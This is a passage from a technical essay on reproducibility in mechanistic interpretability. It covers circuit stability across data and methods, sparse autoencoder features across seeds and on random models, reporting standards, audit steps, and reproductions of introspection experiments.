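| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.30 |

Rewording the prompts gave an average index of 0.80 and an average error of 0.15. This error is much lower than in the other two tests partly because the rewording test left out subject–verb agreement, on which the Llama circuits do very badly. On the five combinations that all three tests share, the average error was 0.38 with resampling, 0.16 with new data and 0.15 with rewording.

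For an average score, resampling a data set causes about as much variation as drawing a new one of the same size, so a test on resampled data and a test on new data should give similar results. But the Llama-3.2-1B circuits for indirect objects disagree with the model on 66% of prompts in one test and 15% in the other, which suggests that the tests also differed in something else, perhaps the number of prompts. Méloux and colleagues' interpretation of the gap, that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges, is therefore doubtful.

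The perfect index for GPT-2 small on agreement needs checking too. The reported KL divergence between the circuit and the full model is zero, but it can't be exactly zero if they give different answers 8% of the time.

Changing the method can alter a circuit as much as changing the data. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 greater-than circuits for GPT-2 small by varying several choices at once, including how to average the scores and what to replace the missing activations with. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared, so the circuits clearly came from the same small part of the model. But only four edges in their list of the most common ones appear in over 80% of the circuits (the accompanying text says seven). When they corrupted the prompts with random noise, the similarity between circuits varied most at an intermediate noise level.

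### Why the edges can change while the score stays the same

For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, six of seven versions of the method gave circuits with an error of 0.19 or 0.20. Two of these circuits, with 28 and 10 edges, had a Jaccard index of 0.086, which implies that they share only three edges.

A search can return two circuits that share few edges but are almost equally faithful, so low overlap doesn't by itself show that the method is unreliable. Suppose ten edges produce nearly all of the behavior, and the search keeps those ten plus ten more from a hundred edges with tiny, nearly equal scores. Small errors in the scores then decide which of the hundred it keeps. Two such circuits would share about 11 edges and have a Jaccard index of 0.38, but their faithfulness would hardly differ, because the edges that changed have almost no effect.

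The other interpretation is that the model contains several circuits that perform the same function. If two attention heads pass on the same information and either is enough, a circuit with one head is as faithful as a circuit with the other. Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability, since even unlimited data wouldn't be enough to identify a single correct circuit. They say their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it.

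Equal scores can also mean that both circuits explain little of the model's behavior. On the indirect-object task, five of the seven versions gave circuits with 3 to 12 edges and an error of 0.69. These five circuits are more likely to be failing on the same prompts than to all be good explanations. The experimenter should therefore also measure the error of an empty circuit.

She can run experiments to tell the two main explanations apart. Using more prompts should reduce disagreements caused by noisy scores. If two methods still disagree, she can remove the edges found only in circuit A from the full model, then do the same for those found only in circuit B, and then remove both sets together. If the model still performs the task without either set on its own but fails without both, the edges are probably backups for each other. If it performs the task after all three removals, the edges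 were probably unimportant.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the search on at least 100 resampled data sets and report the average Jaccard index and the relative spread of the circuit error. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is at least 0.8. Only one of their own eight combinations, GPT-2 small on agreement, reaches that under resampling. They also want researchers to justify their settings and show how the circuit changes with the type and strength of the corruption.

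The 0.8 threshold shouldn't be applied mechanically. A 16-edge circuit that lies entirely within a 28-edge one has an index of only 0.57, so different cut-offs can look like different mechanisms. The index also counts every edge equally, so it doesn't show when a circuit has a stable core and only the other edges change. Reporting how often each edge appears would show this. The study covers only the EAP family and three simple language tasks, but any method that averages noisy scores and then applies a cut-off could have similar problems.

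### Comparing a circuit with random ones

An earlier approach left the circuit fixed and tested it against random circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six published circuits this way. Two were synthetic, in models built to contain a known circuit. The other four came from trained models: the greater-than and indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small, and circuits in smaller models for continuing a repeated sequence (induction) and for predicting variable names in Python documentation.

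They began with three strict criteria. The circuit should do the task as well as the full model, the rest of the model should have no relevant ability once the circuit is removed, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary edges. The synthetic circuits behaved as expected. Of the discovered circuits, the induction circuit met the second and third criteria, the Python circuit met only the third, and the two GPT-2 circuits met none. They could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit without much loss of faithfulness. A circuit passes the first two criteria if the test finds no significant problem, so a small data set makes them easier to pass.

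Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit had the required number of edges, and drew 100 circuits at each size. The greater-than and indirect-object circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. Changing the size of the random circuits is a convenient way to adjust the difficulty of the test. Beating random circuits of equal size is a weak result, like beating isotropic directions, because a few random paths will rarely include the important edges.

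They also found that removing a discovered circuit always did more harm than removing a random one of the same size from the rest of the model. This was not always true when the random circuits could include the discovered circuit's own edges. Such circuits can be partial copies of the discovered one, so a failure against them is hard to interpret, as with the near-copies among sign-randomised steering vectors. The results also depended on the replacement values. With activations from corrupted prompts, removing the greater-than or indirect-object circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This strange result disappeared when they replaced the activations with zeros.

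Neither approach can replace the other, because a circuit can outperform every random circuit and still change when the prompts change, and a search can return the same useless circuit every time.

### Sparse autoencoders and random seeds

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation $h$ into a long list of numbers $z_j$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

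where $b$ is a constant vector. Each direction $d_j$, together with the inputs that switch it on, is a feature. Training makes $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping few features active. In the common TopK design, the autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest numbers.

Sparse autoencoders start training from random weights, so the features they learn can depend on the seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) made an early check and found its training runs robust across two seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement between larger TopK autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order, with only the seed changed. Because the features come out in arbitrary order, they paired them with an algorithm that maximizes total similarity. They counted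 a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

Two autoencoders trained with different seeds shared 30% of their features on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, and 42% on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 each. With nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia features still appeared in only one autoencoder, and some of these had clear, accurate descriptions. So failing to find a feature for deception, for example, in a single autoencoder doesn't show that the model has none.

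Agreement is much higher for small autoencoders. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses one with only 15 features. It compares five seeds in pairs, and on average 93.3% of the features matched.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that high consistency is achievable and report 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. Their measure is the average absolute cosine between paired features, so 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of features are shared. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the 0.7 threshold. In a small synthetic test, Song and colleagues also found TopK far more consistent than the older ReLU type, while Paulo and Belrose found ReLU more consistent on real models.

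Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) support Paulo and Belrose on this point with a larger experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, and estimated how often each feature reappears with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The table includes other designs trained on the same layer. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations.

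| Design | Active features | Explained variance | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU is the most stable but needs nearly three times as many active features as TopK to reconstruct the activations about as well. In TopK autoencoders with 64 active features, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. This is far above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the matching criterion is looser because it ignores the encoder and allows two features to match the same partner.

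The unstable features matter less than their number suggests. They are active less often and respond mostly to surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing them barely changes the model's predictions. Longer training reduced their share only to about 8%.

Gerasimov and colleagues also suggest an explanation similar to the second reading of unstable circuits. The unstable features from one seed span roughly the same region of activation space as those from another, so each autoencoder may represent the same region with different axes. In synthetic data, 20 true features that lay in one plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while 80 unrestricted ones reappeared almost always. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear because the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the full space. Even a random region of that size would contain about 60% of a random vector's squared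 length, so the overlap between seeds has to be compared with that figure. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism explains every unstable feature.

A shared seed can also inflate the agreement between autoencoders. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so similarities between them may partly come from their starting weights.

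### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

If autoencoder features reveal what a model has learned, an autoencoder trained on a random model should look worse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the untrained step-0 checkpoints and also replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, with and without keeping the original token embeddings. (A researcher who tried this with the faulty single-file step 0 of Pythia-2.8B would have compared a trained model with itself.)

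A language model described what activates each feature, and each description was scored by how well it helped a model recognise the activating tokens. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and were further apart in the smallest models. Scores were close to chance only when every token got a fresh random embedding each time it appeared.

Even so, the two sets of features can differ. A random network still passes on which token it received, and a feature that responds to one token is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but not in random ones.

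Feature stability also distinguishes trained models from randomly initialised ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many feature descriptions still scored well.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They froze its encoder or decoder at random values, or kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. These partly random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders; 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few features; and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits.

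The version with limited movement is less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves room for a learned component 0.6 times the vector's length. Even if two such autoencoders learned the same components from different seeds, their features would have cosines of at most about 0.36, apart from chance overlaps. Nearly all would fall below the 0.7 threshold, so comparing seeds should reveal a problem that the standard scores don't detect.

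Korznikov and colleagues also built synthetic activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four sparse autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. So even if the features that reappear across seeds are real, they may leave out most of the rare ones.

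| Kind of result | Unit to resample | Null comparison | Stability measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whole templates, refitting the probe if its direction matters | Random labels per template; real labels shuffled within templates | Score on held-out templates; cosine between refitted directions |
| Circuit | Prompts or their templates, repeating the search each time | Random circuits of equal and larger size; an empty circuit | Average Jaccard index; relative spread of the circuit error |
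| Sparse autoencoder | Training seeds | Autoencoders trained on a randomised model; autoencoders with frozen random parts | Share of features that reappear at a stated cosine |

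## What to publish, and how to re-run someone else's result

If the experimenter in the invented example publishes only "layer 14, strength 2, a gain of 6 points", another team trying to repeat her checks has to guess most of what it needs. The missing details fit in a few small files, and they let a reader check much of her analysis without loading the model.

### The minimum record

The table shows what she should publish. Every entry is invented, and the digests are shortened.

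| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Repository and commit `4be1…`; SHA-256 digests of the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template |
| Software and hardware | One A100 processor; library versions; commit of her own code; attention implementation; TF32 off; batches of 8 in the listed order |
| Number format | Stored in bfloat16, run in 32-bit |
| Data | All questions and contrast pairs, the set each belongs to, and the split fingerprint `c07a…` |
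| Steering vector | A file of 4,096 numbers with digest `91d3…`; mean difference of 400 pairs, not rescaled, length 5 |
| Intervention | Added to the output of layer 14, counting from 1, at strength 2, at the last token of the prompt only |
| Scores | For every question and condition: identifier, template, both answers' logits, chosen answer |
| Random directions | 99 vectors of length 10, their digest, and their scores on all 200 questions |
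| Random seeds | For the split, the random directions and the bootstrap |
| Scorer | A program that picks the answer with the higher logit; no judge model |
| Other runs | Every layer and strength tried on the selection set; one run that stopped because a fingerprint didn't match |

Publishing the layer-numbering convention matters because some software counts the embedding output as layer 0 and some starts with the first layer after the embedding, so "layer 14" can mean two different places. Publishing the vector itself also removes any doubt about its sign and length.

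If a language model had judged the answers, she would need to record its exact version, prompt and raw output, and how often it agreed with people. Luo and colleagues had an automatic judge label 246,528 answers. Compared with three human raters, it scored 0.562 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives rare and common labels equal weight. The team had required 0.80, so they treated its labels as exploratory. Saving the answers is just as important, because if a company withdraws the judge model, someone will have to score them again with another one.

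### Why every score is worth saving

The uncertainty of the 6-point effect depends on how many questions steering improved and how many it worsened, which can't be recovered from the totals of 80 and 92 correct answers. The totals would be the same if steering improved 12 questions and worsened none, or if it improved 92 and worsened 80. If we treat the questions as independent, the 95% interval would run from 2.7 to 9.3 points in the first case and from −6.8 to 18.8 in the second. A reader with the score for each question can compute the right interval, resample whole templates, or use the margin between the answers instead of accuracy. With the scores for the 99 random directions, the reader can also recount how many matched the steering vector and see how the experimenter treated ties.

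A reader can also measure the saved vectors' lengths and their cosine similarities with the steering vector, and compute the overlap $A$ from the 400 saved pair differences. These checks don't need a graphics processor, but testing a new direction or strength does.

Luo and colleagues relied on such records in their later analysis of cosine similarities. They regenerated the sign-randomised directions from the seed, and the lengths matched the recorded ones to within 2 parts in $10^{16}$. Their scripts rebuild the main tables in under a minute on an ordinary processor. A software update could change the vectors a seed produces, just as it could change a data split, so the seed should always be published with the library version and a digest of the vectors.

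### Deciding before looking, and keeping a log

The experimenter should write down her layer, strength, scoring rule and analysis, and what result would count as success, before she opens the confirmation set. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether she chose the scoring rule because it suited the result.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun wrote such rules for a study of when models become steerable during training. The rules allowed an "indeterminate" verdict and banned changing thresholds afterwards. On one question the six model sizes split three to three. One of the three had counted as a clear result only because the upper end of its interval was below zero by about 6 parts in a trillion. Xun applied the rule anyway and reported no verdict. (Counting that model the other way would also have given "indeterminate".)

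Xun also kept an append-only log, where entries can be added but not changed or removed. It records the faulty 2.8B checkpoints, a server restart after 174 of 192 test units, and a repair to the code that combined the results, with digests of the files before and after. According to Xun, that repair was the only code change after the decisive data existed.

For a second study, *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), Xun went further and wrote in advance the sentences to publish for each possible outcome. The experiment used a detector to decide when a small model needed steering. Xun first read the failed test as showing that steering had disturbed the model without helping it. But the saved records of individual answers showed that the detector had never fired in the 2,400 cases that needed steering, so the model had run unsteered. Xun added the correction to the log and reported both readings.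 A follow-up without the detector found that steering did help, but much less than the planned threshold required.

Failed runs belong in the log because they show how many attempts it took to get the published result. Luo and colleagues kept theirs, including a GPU program that didn't work and an earlier study in which both effects had the wrong sign. They also disclose that they corrected an analysis program after seeing its output, because it had pooled questions they had planned to keep separate. One review file no longer matched its signed digest, but re-running the original program recreated the signed version exactly.

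### What a log can't prove if its authors keep it

In a chained log, each entry's digest also covers the previous digest. If $e_k$ is the text of entry $k$ and $H$ is the hash function, then

$$d_k = H(d_{k-1}, e_k)$$

Changing entry 10 therefore changes every later digest. Anyone who holds the whole log can still change an entry and recompute the chain in less than a second, so the chain only protects against changes made after an outsider has received a copy of a later digest.

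Xun's chain uses MD5, a poor choice here because the keeper of a log writes all of its files and could prepare two with the same digest. Nothing suggests that Xun did this, but SHA-256 would rule it out with no extra work. Xun has also promised to release the *Lagged Coupling* log and code only with the paper's final version. The paper already prints digests of its file lists, and readers will be able to use these to check that the released files are the ones it describes, but not whether the decisions came before the data.

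Before the confirmation run, the experimenter can send the digest of her plan to a public registry or a timestamping service, which proves that the plan existed by that date. The date of a Git commit doesn't prove this, because the author can set it. Even with an outside timestamp, she could have looked at the data earlier, left out failed runs, or registered several plans and published the one that worked. To rule out an early look, someone else has to write or hold the confirmation questions and run the final test.

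### The order of an audit

A second team should start with the cheapest checks and change as little as possible at each step.

| Step | What a mismatch points to |
|---|---|
| 1. Verify the files | Another version, a converted copy or an edited data set |
| 2. Recompute the statistics from the saved scores | A mistake in the analysis, dropped questions or an undisclosed rule |
| 3. Re-run a few questions | If the unsteered scores differ: the prompt, tokenizer, number format or software. If only the steered ones differ: the layer, token position, sign or scale |
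| 4. Re-run everything, starting from the contrast pairs | An undocumented step in building the vector, or saved scores from another run |
| 5. Write new questions, then try another model | Chance, dependence on the original wording, or a real limit to the effect |

In step 3, the team should pick questions at random and add a few with very small margins, where rounding is most likely to change the answer. If 20 of the 200 saved scores were wrong, a random sample of 10 would catch at least one wrong score about two-thirds of the time, and a sample of 30 would do so 97% of the time.

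In step 4, the team should compare its rebuilt vector with the published one before scoring any questions. If the vectors differ by more than rounding can explain, the problem is in the contrast pairs or the averaging. If the vectors match but the answers don't, the problem is in how one of the teams applied the vector.

A mismatch in step 5 is much harder to interpret. Suppose the team writes 200 new questions from 50 new templates, and both experiments have a standard error of 4.4 points, as they would if changes within a template had a correlation of 0.5. The difference between the two effects then has a standard error of

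$$\sqrt{4.4^2 + 4.4^2} \approx 6.2$$

points. A second result of zero would be entirely compatible with the first result of 6. The team should therefore report an interval for the difference, and it needs many more templates if it wants to show that the effect has disappeared.

### A failure on another model

Failing to reproduce a result on another model can settle little about the original, as with Anthropic's research on introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) steered Claude models with concept vectors, told them that a "thought" might have been injected, and asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Outsiders don't have Claude's weights, so they can't re-run the original experiment and have to start at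 the last step of the audit.

One attempt to reproduce the result on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had no successes in 400 trials. It used two of Lindsey's concepts, five injection strengths and two versions of the prompt. The main tests injected the vector at layer 84 of 126, about two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth at which Claude had been most sensitive. At low strengths the model wrote normally and didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths it produced gibberish that named the concept.

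In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested the same model with 821 concepts and got a positive result. They counted only coherent answers and averaged over several strengths.

| Layer in Llama 3.1 405B | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 | Noticed an injection in 31.7% of trials and named the right concept in 12.9% |
| 70 | Noticed an injection in 4.3%, the lowest rate |
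| 80 | Named the right concept in 0.7%, the lowest rate |

In 50 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to notice one.

The two results are compatible. The failed attempt also tried layers 70, 90 and 100, but nothing near layer 30. If the true success rate were 0.7%, 400 independent trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time, and more often if many answers were gibberish. Two concepts may also not be representative of 821. The attempt used an 8-bit quantised copy of the model, which might have affected the result. The strengths can't be compared unless both teams scaled their vectors the same way.

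The 400 failures are therefore evidence against the broad claim that any large model with similar training will show the behaviour at about the same relative depth. They provide almost no evidence about whether Lindsey measured Claude correctly. Lindsey also found that the results depend heavily on how developers train a model after its initial training on text, so differences between Claude and Llama are unsurprising.

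A success on another model doesn't confirm the original explanation either. Lederman and Mahowald think their models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. When Qwen3-235B, their other model, named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. It named the right concept much less often when the steering stopped at the end of the prompt, which suggests that the vector was pushing the model to say the word. Qwen also has some tendency to say yes to strange questions when steered. At one of the better settings, it said it felt that it had hands in 29% of trials, although it said yes to the introspection question more often. Someone with access to Claude would have to run the same controls to find out whether this explanation applies to it.

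*Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the detection result in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and reports that it depends strongly on the prompt. Because even the wording can matter, teams should publish their exact prompts whether or not they reproduce a result.

### A call for auditable interpretability

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that the field needs a shared system for this kind of checking. They start from two peer-reviewed papers about small networks trained on group multiplication, such as working out the result of two successive shuffles. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained the network's method with matrices that represent the group's elements, while Stander and colleagues (2024) explained it with cosets, which divide a group into equal parts. Wu and colleagues (2025) later found that each explanation was partly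 right, and that the two couldn't be compared directly because the papers had used different methods.

The proposed system would have a public platform where researchers post re-runs, failures, criticisms and partial results that don't fit in a paper. The community would turn the lessons from these posts into guidelines that anyone can challenge and revise. Software would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and warn everyone who relies on the claim if an assumption turns out to be false.

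Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an imagined model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors fix the checkpoint, code, seeds and test data, and reproduce the main plots. The study fails only when they examine its measure, the probability of the answer "urgent", because an exact re-run can't reveal that the measure is misleading. Suppose a change inside the model raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.30 to 0.40 and that of "non urgent" from 0.20 to 0.30. The change looks helpful by the study's measure, but the logit difference, $\ln(p_{\text{urgent}}/p_{\text{non urgent}})$, falls from 0.41 to 0.29, so the model now favours "urgent" less strongly over "non urgent".

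Lan and colleagues respond to the worry that standards would stifle a young field by saying the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. They respond to the argument that a method is good enough if it works by pointing out that somebody still has to define "works", for example by choosing a benchmark that resembles real use. Both replies are sensible, but the proposal is untested. They acknowledge that the platform depends on active users whom they haven't yet recruited. They hope public profiles and credit for small contributions will attract these users, but that may not be enough when careers depend on new papers. Their suggestion to score claims automatically is less convincing than the rest, because the scores would depend on someone's judgement of how much each piece of evidence should count.

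Researchers already have some need for records that can change after publication. Lederman and Mahowald, for example, decided that an earlier version of their paper had misread one of its controls and explained why in an appendix, but readers of the earlier version have no simple way to learn about the correction.

### How much record is enough

The files for the invented experiment, including the 400 pair differences, take up about 10 megabytes, so storage is no reason to leave anything out. Preparing the files does take time, though. If the questions can't be public because they are harmful or under a restrictive licence, the experimenter can publish their digests and scores and share the text on request.

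A full chained log takes much more work. The experiments in *Located but Not Releasable* used only 4.22 hours of GPU time, and writing its 25 log entries and the criteria behind them probably took far longer. Elaborate records can also have faults, such as Luo and colleagues' mismatched review file.

For an exploratory experiment, it is reasonable to publish a smaller set: the model commit and file digests, the split with its fingerprint, the vector and the code that applies it, the score for every question in every condition, and a plain list of everything the experimenter tried. Digests exposed the cloned Pythia checkpoints, recorded commits made it possible to trace the 14M and 31M mix-up, and records of individual answers led to a correction of Xun's first reading. These are only the known cases, so they can't show which errors are most common. But each item in the smaller set is easy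 to save, and most are hard to reconstruct later.

If she has to drop something from this set, she should keep the individual scores. Another team can't recover 200 pairs of answers from two totals, whereas it can often work out a missing library version by trial and error. The outside timestamp and the independently held questions are worth the extra trouble when other people will act on the result, for instance when a developer wants to use the vector as a safeguard in a released model.
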